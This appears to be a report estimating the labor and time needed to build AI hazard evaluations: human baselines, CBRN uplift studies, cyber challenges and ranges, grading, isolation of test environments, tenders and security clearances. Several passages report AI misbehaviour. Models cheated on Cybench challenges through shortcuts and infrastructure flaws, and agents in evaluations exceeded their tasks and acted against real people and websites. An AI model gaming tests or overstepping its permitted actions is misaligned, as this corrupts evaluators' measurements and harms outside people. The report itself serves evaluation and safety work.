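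The human participants and the models also worked from different instructions. Participants received an early version with more hints about method. The team later simplified the instructions for the models and changed the setup and scoring of the robot task. To match the final version exactly, the team would have had to repeat the human attempts. On the robot task alone, that would have taken nine people up to five hours each, or up to 45 more hours. A project can avoid this by finishing its revisions before it collects the human baseline.

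The items need two pilots, a small one followed by a larger one. The small pilot is enough to find faulty items. If an unclear instruction would confuse 30% of specialists, the chance that it confuses at least one of *n* participants is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 66% with three people, 83% with five and 97% with ten. Three to five people per item will therefore find most of the serious problems, and the item's author can fix them before the larger pilot begins.

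A precise baseline needs many more people. The average score of 33% on fragment design has a standard error of 12 percentage points. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so halving it would take 48 people instead of 12, and up to 240 hours for that task. Doing the same for all three tasks would take about 700 hours, or 4.7 person-months.

The extra precision from more participants would have made little difference here, because the best models scored above 90% on fragment design. More participants are worth paying for when people and models have similar scores. Otherwise, the money is better spent giving a few specialists realistic tools and a stronger reason to try hard.

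### Upper limits on hours in the study of novices

Novices need more time than specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices up to 90 minutes for the same kinds of multiple-choice questions that experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer. The study compared novices who could use several models with novices who had only the internet. It doesn't report total hours, but an upper limit can be calculated from its time limits and its numbers of tasks and participants.

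| Test | Longest time per task (hours) | Tasks | Participants per task | Most hours possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 13 | 1 | 15 | 195 |
| ABC-Bench | 5 | 3 | 15 | 225 |
| World Class Biology | 6 | 20 | 2 | 240 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 60 | 2 | 180 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 40 | 2 | 120 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 40 | 2 | 120 |
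| LAB-Bench | 1.5 | 28 | 2 | 84 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 | 18 | 1 | 72 |
| Total | | | | 1,236 |

The maximum of 1,236 hours equals 8.2 person-months. The actual total is probably lower, because participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last half-hourly report.

The researchers don't say whether "participants per task" covers both groups together or each group separately. For the coding tasks in the first two rows, it almost certainly covers both. Fifteen participants on each of four tasks makes 60 places, which were filled by the 47 participants with technical backgrounds, who typically did one task each. Counting each group separately would make 120 places, far too many for 47 people.

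The hours spent on the written tasks are less clear. The ten participants without a science background did all of these tasks in their two months. If the counts cover both groups, each person worked at most 82 hours, or about nine hours a week. If the counts are per group, the maximum is 163 hours each, which is also feasible for paid staff, and the maximum for the whole study rises to 2,052 hours, or 13.7 person-months.

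Novices' time is not always much cheaper than specialists' time. The study paid $50 an hour for coding tasks and $28 an hour for written tasks. The coding rate was higher than the hourly pay of a biologist who used the full five hours on ABC-Bench. At the lower ceiling, the wage bill would be about $44,000.

In the study, novices with access to models answered over 17% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But models alone often did better than novices using them, so a human study may not show the most a model can do.

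A few participants in the study found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and gathered more on other tests. Published questions are therefore a poor choice for a pilot in which people can search the internet.

The other mishap affected Long-Form Virology, a sequence of six tasks that follows two hours of reading. The instructions for the human participants left out a requirement that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last task. The researchers marked people on the other seven, so the human scores are not strictly comparable with the models'. Repeating the last task with the same 15 people would take up to 30 hours. If none of them could return, new participants would have to do the whole sequence, which could take 195 hours. One person checking the instructions against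 the marking criteria would probably have caught the omission in an hour or two.

### Grading open answers

The multiple-choice tests in that study cost little to mark. When specialists have to grade open answers, the grading expense recurs each time someone tests a new model.

For the trial run of the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, Ackerman and colleagues had 15 specialists each rate roughly 200 to 400 of a model's responses on five scales. In total, the specialists rated responses 3,000 to 6,000 times, giving five scores each time. Assuming three minutes per response, the grading took 150 to 300 hours, or one to two person-months. Repeating it for six models a year would take 6 to 12 person-months of specialist time, even if no new questions were written.

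Uplift studies that ask people to write long plans need much more grading. The largest documented example is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights, the research firm that led work on the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark. Non-specialists planned a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, without carrying out any part of it, to test whether an unreleased model helped them.

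To recruit participants, the team invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. Staff vetted every registrant by hand, because participants had to have some scientific training but not too much. In chemistry and biology, for example, they needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. This left 527 usable participants, about 7.5% of those invited. At that rate, a study that needs 100 participants has to invite about 1,300 people.

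The team divided the participants in each field into three groups. One group wrote plans with only the internet, and another with the model's help. The third wrote plans with the internet on one day and revised them with the model on another. The third group let the researchers measure how much the model improved an existing plan, but each person in it produced two plans to grade.

The group sizes in the paper's table add up to 531, four more than the stated total. Of these people, 178 worked on both days, so the study produced about 709 plans. Two technical specialists and two specialists in the operations of terrorist or criminal groups rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. If the two ratings of either type were too far apart, a third specialist of that type also rated the plan. Each plan therefore received four to six ratings, for a total of about 2,800 to 4,300.

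Sixty-seven specialists did this work, averaging 42 to 63 ratings each. For each rating, technical specialists judged the accuracy, completeness and chance of success of each stage of a plan, then made two estimates for the whole plan. Gupta and colleagues don't report how long the ratings took, so the table's half hour per rating is an assumption, as are the five minutes to vet each registrant. The session lengths and the ratio of facilitators to participants come from the study.

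| Work | Basis | Hours | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | 2,000 registrants | 167 | 1.1 |
| First planning day | 531 people for 6 hours | 3,186 | 21.2 |
| Second planning day | 178 people for 4 hours | 712 | 4.7 |
| Facilitators | One for every 5 to 15 participants | 260–780 | 1.7–5.2 |
| Specialist ratings | 2,836 to 4,254 ratings | 1,418–2,127 | 9.5–14.2 |
| Total | | 5,743–6,972 | 38–46 |

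The specialists supplied between a quarter and a third of these hours. Each would have worked 21 to 32 hours, which a busy academic might spread over several weeks. The total is sensitive to the assumed rating time. If each rating took an hour, grading would take 19 to 28 person-months. The total also leaves out the time spent designing the scenarios, reviewing each plan for quality before it went to the specialists, and analyzing the results.

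By the study's own criteria, the model gave material help only in the radiological field. Amazon then added safeguards, and in follow-up tests the model no longer crossed the thresholds. Gupta and colleagues say that relying on human experts is a significant limitation in cost and scale. They suggest that AI systems could produce first scores for experts to confirm, once this method has been carefully compared with all-human grading.

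A smaller project could save most of this labor by testing one field and dropping the group that worked on both days. With 45 people in each of two groups, it would have 90 plans and 360 to 540 ratings. At half an hour per rating, grading would take 180 to 270 hours, or 1.2 to 1.8 person-months. But the project could detect only fairly large effects, and it could not show whether a model helps people improve plans they already have.

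### The calendar time of a laboratory trial

Laboratory trials take longer still, because participants have to carry out physical experiments. The 2026 trial followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as randomized and preregistered. It found no significant benefit from models on its main measure, and modest benefits at intermediate steps.

If each novice worked one day a week, an assumption made only to give a sense of scale, they alone would have contributed about 9,200 hours, or 61 person-months. Few of those hours required a specialist. Specialists would have been needed to design the experiments, supervise the laboratory and judge the results, but their hours are not public.

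OpenAI released o3, whose virology score prompted the trial, in April 2025, and the paper came out in February 2026. If design began after that score appeared, the trial took at most about ten months from design to publication. The laboratory work took eight weeks, less than a fifth of that time. The rest had to cover design, ethics and security review, recruitment, analysis and writing.

Models changed considerably in those ten months. By the time the paper appeared, Zhai and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 4.6 on their corrected exam questions. The computer-based study of novices had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about halfway through data collection. The researchers made it available at once, but only 11% of participants used it, and their paper came out nine months later.

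A trial of this length cannot fit into the week or so that an outside evaluator may have with an unreleased model. Amazon could run its study before release because it owned the model. An outside group can shorten the wait by recruiting participants, training graders and piloting the tasks on an older model before access begins. This preparation does not shorten the participants' work, which took only one or two days per person for the planning sessions in the Amazon study but would take eight weeks for a laboratory trial of that length.

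## Building offensive-cyber tasks and test networks

A cyber task needs a working target as well as a question. Someone has to set up software or a network with a weakness, show that an attacker could exploit it, and isolate the model from all other systems. A security specialist has to plan and test the attack, but packaging, resetting and monitoring the target is mostly engineering work.

Projects get their targets by adopting challenges from hacking competitions, rebuilding real software with a publicly known vulnerability, or commissioning a cyber range. The table gives the estimated labor for one challenge, one vulnerability or one range. Only the total for a rebuilt vulnerability, 5 to 24 hours, comes from a published figure, and its even split between specialists and engineers is an assumption. The basis for the other rows is below.

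| Method | Specialist hours | Engineering hours | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a competition challenge | 5 | 3 | Models may have seen the published solution in training |
| Rebuild a known vulnerability | 2.5–12 | 2.5–12 | The environment or the scoring rule may be faulty |
| Commission a range | 310–614 | 230–684 | Models may overtake the range while it is being built |

### Adopting competition challenges

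*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) assembled 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four professional-level competitions. The organizers had already written the vulnerable programs, hidden the flags and published solutions to most of the challenges. The competitions also supplied human solve times, so the researchers didn't have to collect their own. The fastest team needed 2 minutes for the easiest challenge and almost 25 hours for the hardest.

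The team still had a good deal of work to do. Many published challenges no longer run or can't be solved, so it first rated competitions on how many of their challenges worked, how easy they were to start and how good the written solutions were. It then wrote a script to solve each challenge it chose, and software checked that the script recovered the right flag. The team also divided challenges into intermediate questions so that a model could earn partial credit.

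The paper credits 20 people with significant work on between one and eight challenges each, but doesn't give their hours. There are 64 such contributions across the 40 challenges, so many challenges took more than one person. The table uses an assumed eight hours per challenge, made up of two for understanding and scripting the solution, two for the intermediate questions, one for reading the first model runs and three for packaging and automatic tests. At that rate, 40 challenges take 320 hours, or 2.1 person-months, plus any time spent on challenges that turn out not to work.

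The fastest team's time is a good guide to which challenges are harder, but it is a poor measure of labor because a team may have several members and the fastest of several thousand teams is not typical. For the largest competition, Zhang, Perry and colleagues measured time from the start of the event, so a team that solved other challenges first looks slower than it was. To find out how long an ordinary professional takes, a project has to pay for its own timings.

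Adopted challenges also become less useful over time. In the main 2024 test, the best model solved 17.5% of Cybench, and no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 was solving 94% by July 2026. Much of the rise must come from better models, but the solutions are public, and models trained since 2024 may have seen them. Replacing the set with challenges from newer competitions would take another two person-months each time.

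Running the tasks is inexpensive. GPT-5.5's three attempts at each of 39 challenges cost about $42. But Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, so their scores measure the models' safeguards. To measure skill, an evaluator has to arrange access to a version of the model that will attempt the tasks.

Longer challenges can leave more room for models to improve. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) adopted ten challenges that each simulate a complete computer. They accepted only challenges with public solutions, which they used to divide each challenge into checkpoints. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, though the study left out the more expensive models. The team also set aside 20 harder challenges for later use. Adopting spare challenges early makes sense if the same engineers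 can package them all at the same time.

### Rebuilding known vulnerabilities

Competition challenges are puzzles, and some resemble real attacks only loosely. For more realism, a team can install an old version of a real program with a known flaw. In *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. They considered every vulnerability published in a US government database over six weeks in 2024 and kept the ones they could reproduce in free, open-source web applications.

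For each of the 40 vulnerabilities, the team packaged the application with its database and wrote an exploit, which is a program or input that takes advantage of the flaw. If nobody had published an exploit, they worked one out from the description of the flaw and the code change that fixed it. Setup and exploit together typically took 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability. At that rate, all 40 would take 200 to 960 person-hours, or 1.3 to 6.4 person-months.

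The true figure is higher because the 5 to 24 hours don't include time spent on vulnerabilities the team dropped because it couldn't reproduce them. If, for example, one attempt in three failed after eight hours of work, the failures would add four hours per accepted vulnerability, or 160 hours (about one person-month) for the whole set.

Scoring is harder than in a competition, because a model may attack a real application in a way its builders did not expect. Zhu and colleagues defined eight outcomes that count as a successful attack, such as taking the site offline or changing its database, and wrote software for each application to detect them.

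CVE-Bench's scoring later needed repairs. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes two revised versions. The first fixed design problems that an audit had found, and the second replaced one of the criteria for success. Scores on the original version had risen from at most 13% in March 2025 to 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Some of that 90% may come from the faulty scoring, and a team that wants comparable results has to rerun older models on the revised version.

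Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, report similar labor for a more elaborate set. They rebuilt 25 real software systems and 40 vulnerabilities for which organizations had paid rewards, and say that adding a system or task takes up to tens of hours. The work for each vulnerability ran roughly as follows:

- install the software, start its servers and fill its databases with data;
- reproduce the flaw from the original bug report, which often leaves out steps;
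- turn the steps into an exploit that runs in the model's environment;
- test the official fix, or write one if none exists;
- write checks that the software still works, and run them several times to weed out unreliable ones.

Team members reviewed each other's code at every stage and read the models' runs by hand.

Evaluators can make several tasks from one rebuilt vulnerability, which reduces the labor per task. BountyBench uses each of its 40 vulnerabilities in three tasks (finding the flaw, exploiting it and fixing it), for 120 tasks in total. If each vulnerability and each of the 25 systems took 20 hours to build, the whole set took 1,300 hours, or 8.7 person-months, which is about 11 hours per task. Evaluators can also make a task harder without building anything new by giving the model only the type of flaw, or no hint at all, instead of the full bug report. They can do this once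 models solve the easy version.

Bug reports, like competition solutions, are public, so models may have learned about these flaws in training. About 85% of the BountyBench reports dated from 2024 or 2025, which was recent enough to limit the problem, but only for a short time. Coding agents can now do some of the rebuilding, as in *SEC-bench Pro* (2026). This might make it easier to keep adding new vulnerabilities.

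### Timing professionals

Timing professionals on the same tasks helps evaluators interpret a model's score, because a model that solves tasks that take professionals ten hours could save an attacker far more work than one that solves ten-minute tasks. The largest documented timing effort is for METR's HCAST, a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the professionals worked in the same environment as the models and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating.

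The study used 286 of about 460 attempts. It excluded failed attempts, attempts that broke the rules, and attempts at tasks outside the part of HCAST it used. At that rate, getting three usable completion times takes nearly five attempts. Leaving out failures also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have needed longest are the most likely to give up or run out of time. For tasks that nobody completed, the researchers had to estimate a time.

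AISI relies on estimates even more. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, experts attempted just over a third of the tasks in its main cyber suite under timed conditions, and experts estimated the times for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12. AISI has few human times for any of the six.

Getting five usable human times for each of the six long tasks would take about 48 attempts, if attempts produced usable times as often as in HCAST. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, that is 390 to 580 hours, or 2.6 to 3.9 person-months of specialist work. That effort would be better spent on longer tasks, because Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. More precise human times for these six would do little to show how much further its abilities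 extend.

Evaluators can set realistic tasks without building a test network by using a live one. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) asked ten professionals to look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines. Each received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, for a total of $20,000 and at least 100 hours. Together, the participants found 49 different vulnerabilities. The researchers' own AI agent came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

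The work shifts from building to supervision and scoring. Participants had to agree to rules against destructive actions, and researchers worked with the university's IT staff to assess and fix each flaw. There was no answer key, so the team had to devise a scale for each finding's difficulty and severity. The test is hard to repeat for a new model because the university fixes what the participants find. It also does not give times for fixed tasks, because only one or two people found most of the vulnerabilities.

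### Commissioning a range

AISI's first ranges came from a contractor. In a testimonial on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI credits the security company with designing and building the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks. One of these ranges is The Last Ones, the 20-hour company network that Mythos Preview completed in April. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the range's 32 steps into nine milestones so that software can give partial credit for an unfinished attack.

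A builder starts with an attack path, the sequence of weaknesses that leads from the attacker's first foothold to the goal. SpecterOps bases its paths on attacks its staff have carried out for clients. Engineers then set up the machines, user accounts and connections, and specialists place a weakness at each step and confirm that it works. A specialist who did not build the test network should then attempt the whole attack, since a step that works alone may fail after the previous one has changed the network. Engineers also need a way to run several copies of the network and restore each to its starting state.

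AISI's public posts about The Last Ones describe its length and the models' results but not the labor needed to build it, and SpecterOps advertises its ranges without a build time or price. The estimate below is for a 32-step range and assumes that each step takes as long to build as one CVE-Bench vulnerability, with the hours split evenly between specialists and engineers. Some steps, such as looking around the network, need less work.

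| Work | Basis | Specialist hours | Engineering hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack path | Two people for a week | 80 | – |
| Weaknesses | 32 steps at 5 to 24 hours | 80–384 | 80–384 |
| Network, accounts, isolation and resets | Assumed | – | 150–300 |
| Human trials | Three people for 20 hours, and one repeat after repairs | 80 | – |
| Reading trial runs | Ten model runs at 7 hours | 70 | – |
| Total | | 310–614 | 230–684 |

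The total is 540 to 1,298 hours, or 3.6 to 8.7 person-months. At least 60 of the 80 hours of human trials and the model runs take place after the build is complete, so adding builders would not shorten this stage. A late change to the network may require another 20-hour trial.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April, in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defenses. AISI published results for it on December 1, so building and testing it took less than eight months, unless design work began before April.

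Models can improve a great deal in that time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it more than triples in eight months. A team that commissions a range slightly beyond current models may find that newer models solve it on the first day of testing. Models soon solved both of the ranges AISI had in the spring, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but a newer version then solved it in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six.

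Zero Energy also did not stay difficult for long. The newest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a route into the network, which makes the result better evidence about real attacks. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

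Leaving out the planted route saves specialists the work of placing weaknesses, but it makes the range harder to test. A planted route gives the builders a solution they can rerun after each change. Without one, if every model fails, the evaluators can't tell whether the models weren't capable enough or the network has no way in. A human team can settle the question by breaking in, but if the team fails too, the evaluators still don't know. Milestones are also harder to define in advance when nobody knows which route an attacker will take.

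A project can avoid most of the wait by using an existing range. SpecterOps says it has dozens of ready-made scenarios. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an open set of ranges that other evaluators can run. An open range saves evaluators the cost of building one, but its solutions can end up in training data, as competition solutions do. Evaluators also need to run each model on it more than once, because results vary widely between runs.

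### Checking automatic scores

Software can mark a cyber task without a human, but a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it. Specialists still have to check whether the task is solvable, whether it has an unintended shortcut, and whether a model that passed used the skill the task was meant to measure.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues found two shortcuts in Cybench's setup only by inspecting every model run. Each let a model get the flag without solving the challenge, so the team had to change the environment. They also describe a challenge in OpenAI's tests of o1-preview that could not be solved as intended, but the model got the flag through a flaw in the surrounding infrastructure. The solution script would have shown that the challenge was broken, but it would not have revealed the infrastructure flaw.

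*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts can distort scores. Researchers at the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 of the Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, 78 of 210 passes (37%) involved it. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. For one model, only two of ten passes showed no sign of cheating.

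Cheating was easy because the challenges were public and the models had internet access. A private set in a closed network should produce fewer false passes. Earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of Cybench runs and 3.4% of successful ones. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute their higher rate partly to their broader definition of cheating, which includes failed attempts, and partly to the lack of any instruction against it. Under the strictest instructions, they still found 11 passes obtained by cheating, from eight models.

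Evaluators can't correct a score by subtracting the cheated passes, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the challenge without it. With no instruction against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 had 19 passes, of which eight were clean. With a simple instruction, it had 20 passes, all clean. A hazard evaluation that counted only the eight clean passes would have badly understated what the model could do. Evaluators need to close the shortcut and run the challenge again.

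In the audit, a model read and classified each run, and a pattern search then looked for signs of cheating that the model had missed. The model reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. The researchers added the later stages after reading several hundred runs by hand and finding that the model tended to overlook cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The average run had about 111 messages.

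Kouremetis and colleagues don't report how long people spent on the audit. If reading one run takes 15 minutes, reading all 1,518 would take about 380 hours, or 2.5 person-months. Reading 300 while developing the method and then a tenth of the full set would take about 113 hours. A smaller evaluation may not need the software, since at that rate a person could read one model's 23 runs in less than six hours.

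Long attacks on ranges take far more time to check. Runs in the audit used an average of 3.7 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allows up to 100 million for a run on The Last Ones, 27 times as many. If reading time grows in proportion, a run that uses the full allowance takes nearly seven hours to review, the figure used in the range estimate above. Automatic milestones help reviewers find the relevant parts of a run, but for every new model someone still has to check that it reached each milestone by a valid route.

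### Isolating the test environment

In a cyber evaluation, a model attacks a target, so a gap in the test environment can affect people outside it. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in a cyber evaluation had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. The evaluators had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments.

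AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, so the pause lasted roughly one to two months. Several teams worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and some of the work remained unfinished. A project that plans for isolation from the start can do much of this work while specialists are still writing tasks, whereas doing it after an incident delays every evaluation that depends on the environment.

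In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is the simplest protection, but it adds engineering work. Tasks that relied on outside websites need local copies of them, and the model may need an offline store of the software and manuals an attacker would normally download. The tests also become somewhat less realistic unless engineers reproduce the parts of the internet that matter to the attack.

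Test runs also have to be isolated from one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that used an earlier model's progress on the same target, so the second model's score was a poor measure of what it could have done alone. Al-Kaswan and colleagues prevent this by restoring both the attacking machine and the target to a clean state before each run. They also use full virtual machines because containers, which are lighter but share the core of the host's operating system, are easier to break out of.

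When a test can't be isolated, people have to watch it. During the trial on the university network, a researcher followed the agents' actions at all times and could stop them, while a member of the IT staff monitored the network. The researchers ran their own agent twice, for 16 hours each time. With two people watching, those runs would have taken 64 hours of staff time, nearly two-thirds of the minimum time the ten professionals together spent on the test itself.

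## Contracts, clearances and information-hazard review

Some steps take only a few hours of work but can delay a project for months because someone outside the team has to make a decision. Much of the other work can usually continue during the wait.

| Step | What triggers it | Who decides | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tender or grant | The project needs outside money | The funder | Threat modeling and sample items, at the applicant's own expense |
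| Contract and confidentiality terms | Outsiders will write items, or see private items or an unreleased model | Lawyers on both sides | Work on harmless items |
| Security clearance | Staff need classified information | A government vetting agency | All unclassified work |
| Ethics approval | The project studies people | An ethics board | Writing and checking items, but not collecting data |
| Export-control advice | Sensitive technical information may go abroad or to a foreign national | The project's lawyers, and a licensing authority if the law requires a license | Work by people who may already see the items |
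| Secure storage | Someone is about to write a sensitive item | The institution that will hold the items | Recruitment and harmless items |
| Review before publication | The team wants to share items, methods or results | Specialist reviewers, sometimes with the funder | Private testing of models |

### Tenders and grants

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has put hazard evaluations out to public tender. The European Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and one for offensive cyber risks. Contractors model the risks in workshops with the Office, and the results guide later evaluation work. They also build tests that stay private to the Commission, adapt public ones, and run red-team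 exercises and uplift studies on request.

The call was open by July 17, 2025, when Werner (2025) reported it in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that a consortium it leads had won the CBRN lot. Nine months later the French consulting company Capgemini (2026) announced that the Commission had chosen it to lead a consortium on cyber risks. This is probably the award for the tender's cyber lot, because the tasks Woollacott (2026) lists in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* closely match that lot.

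| Date | Event | Days since July 17, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Bids due | 39 |
| February 2, 2026 | FAR.AI announces the CBRN award | 200 |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office's enforcement powers begin | 381 |
| November 5, 2026 | Capgemini announces the cyber award | 476 |

The wait from the bid deadline to the announcement was about five months for the CBRN lot and more than 14 months for the cyber lot. The parties may have signed the contracts before announcing them, so the actual waits could be shorter.

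The awards came late for the AI Office. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the Office could demand access to leading models from August 2, 2026, and that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. By that date the CBRN consortium had had six months to prepare, and Capgemini announced its selection three months later.

The CBRN work runs for three years. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, will fit existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework and write new ones to fill gaps. The existing tests could be ready fairly soon, but new ones have to wait for at least some of the risk modeling, and then for specialists to write and check the items. A supplier with finished tests can make up some of the time lost to a slow contract award.

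The budget is modest for the length of the contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put it at €9.08 million before the call opened, or about €1.5 million per lot on average. At an assumed €100 an hour, €1.5 million would pay for about 100 person-months, or fewer than three full-time people for three years.

The European Commission plans a separate call for an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity and should be operating in 2027. To have a contractor by the end of that year, the Commission would have to open the call by June 2027 at the pace of the CBRN lot, but would have had to open it by September 2026 at the pace of the cyber lot.

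Smaller purchases can go much faster. The UK government can hold a short competition among suppliers it has approved in advance. In one such purchase for AISI, bids closed on December 5, 2025, RAND Europe won on December 19, and work began on January 5, 2026, according to a contract notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2026).

That contract was worth only £348,959 and paid for methods of monitoring AI risks to critical infrastructure, not for test items. The month also excludes the time suppliers spent getting onto the list and preparing their bids. But the same route can work for evaluations. The AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, used a list of approved AI suppliers to buy a set of automated chemical and biological tests, according to its *LLM Bio Benchmarking*.

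Grants have a simpler first stage. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, accepted short expressions of interest in AI evaluation projects until April 1, 2025 and aimed to reply within two weeks. Applicants then needed more time for a full proposal and a grant agreement. Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

An earlier Open Philanthropy call, for tests of AI agents, gives some idea of the total time from call to published benchmark. It opened in November 2023, and Cybench, one of the benchmarks it funded, came out in 2024, at most 14 months later, although the researchers may have started before the money arrived. The UK and US government institutes then used Cybench to test OpenAI's o1 before its release.

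### Contracts and independence

After an award, the organizations still have to agree on terms. FAR.AI's consortium has three members and three subcontractors. If each of the other five signs one agreement with FAR.AI, they add five agreements to the Commission contract. For hazard evaluations, the terms have to settle who owns the items, who may see them, and whether their authors may reuse them. Ownership affects the price because a supplier that can't resell a private test has to recover its whole cost from one buyer.

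Few projects publish how long these negotiations take. In the RAND Europe case, work started 17 days after the award, a period that included Christmas. Buyers who use a list of approved suppliers can settle many standard terms in advance. A first contract between a university and an AI company could easily take longer, especially if it covers access to an unreleased model.

Some evaluators may also have to show that they are independent of the company whose model they test. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a draft system for scoring them on qualifications and independence. The AI Office presented the draft to experts from 19 organizations on July 15, 2026 and published a report on October 21, which it says may still change. Evaluators would need expertise in the field tested and would have to be free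 from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A group that earns much of its income from one developer might score poorly, and would do better to find this out before hiring specialists.

### Security clearances

Projects need cleared staff if the work involves classified information, such as intelligence about what a particular group of attackers can do. In the United States, an agency first collects the applicant's details. Investigators then check the applicant's background, and officials decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication).

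Published processing times vary widely because they cover different stages and different groups of people.

| What the figure covers | Period | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, fastest 90% of cases | April–June 2026 | 60 days | 40 days |
| Whole process, across the government | October–December 2025 | 205 days | 92 days |
| Whole process, defense contractors, average of all cases | April–June 2026 | 243 days | 197 days |

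The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3* gives the investigation times, and Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* gives the government-wide times. An outside evaluation group should plan with the contractor times, which ClearanceJobs reports from a presentation by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the agency that carries out most of the government's background investigations. A group that planned on 40 days for a Secret clearance could wait another five months for its specialist.

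Most of a contractor's wait for a clearance comes after the investigation. For a Top Secret clearance, the investigation takes an average of 97 days and adjudication takes 126. For a Secret clearance, the averages are 59 and 117 days. Halving the investigation time would therefore shorten a Secret applicant's wait by only about 30 days.

The Performance Accountability Council reports that the investigation time for Top Secret and other high-risk cases fell from 157 days to 60 after growing throughout fiscal year 2024. However, pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, and the Council treats that number as an early sign of delays. It also expects reported times to change when it starts counting every case instead of the fastest 90%.

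Even the official figures are uncertain. Jones found that the government-wide time for a Secret clearance was first reported as 104 days, then as 92 in the next quarter's report, with no mention of the revision. *What DCSA Actually Does* cites a December 2025 review in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that 86% of agencies' timeliness data was inaccurate and a third of the data was off by more than 20%. A careful planner would therefore add several weeks to the estimate.

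The Council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start work earlier, after a preliminary decision based on quick checks, although only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter. A preliminary decision may not give access to classified files, so a biologist might write ordinary items for months before seeing the intelligence the project needs.

### Ethics approval and export-control advice

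Studies of human participants usually need approval from an ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States. Uplift studies clearly count as such studies, and a human baseline might too, depending on the institution and on what the researchers record about the participants. The board reviews risks to participants and how they give consent, not whether the results could help an attacker.

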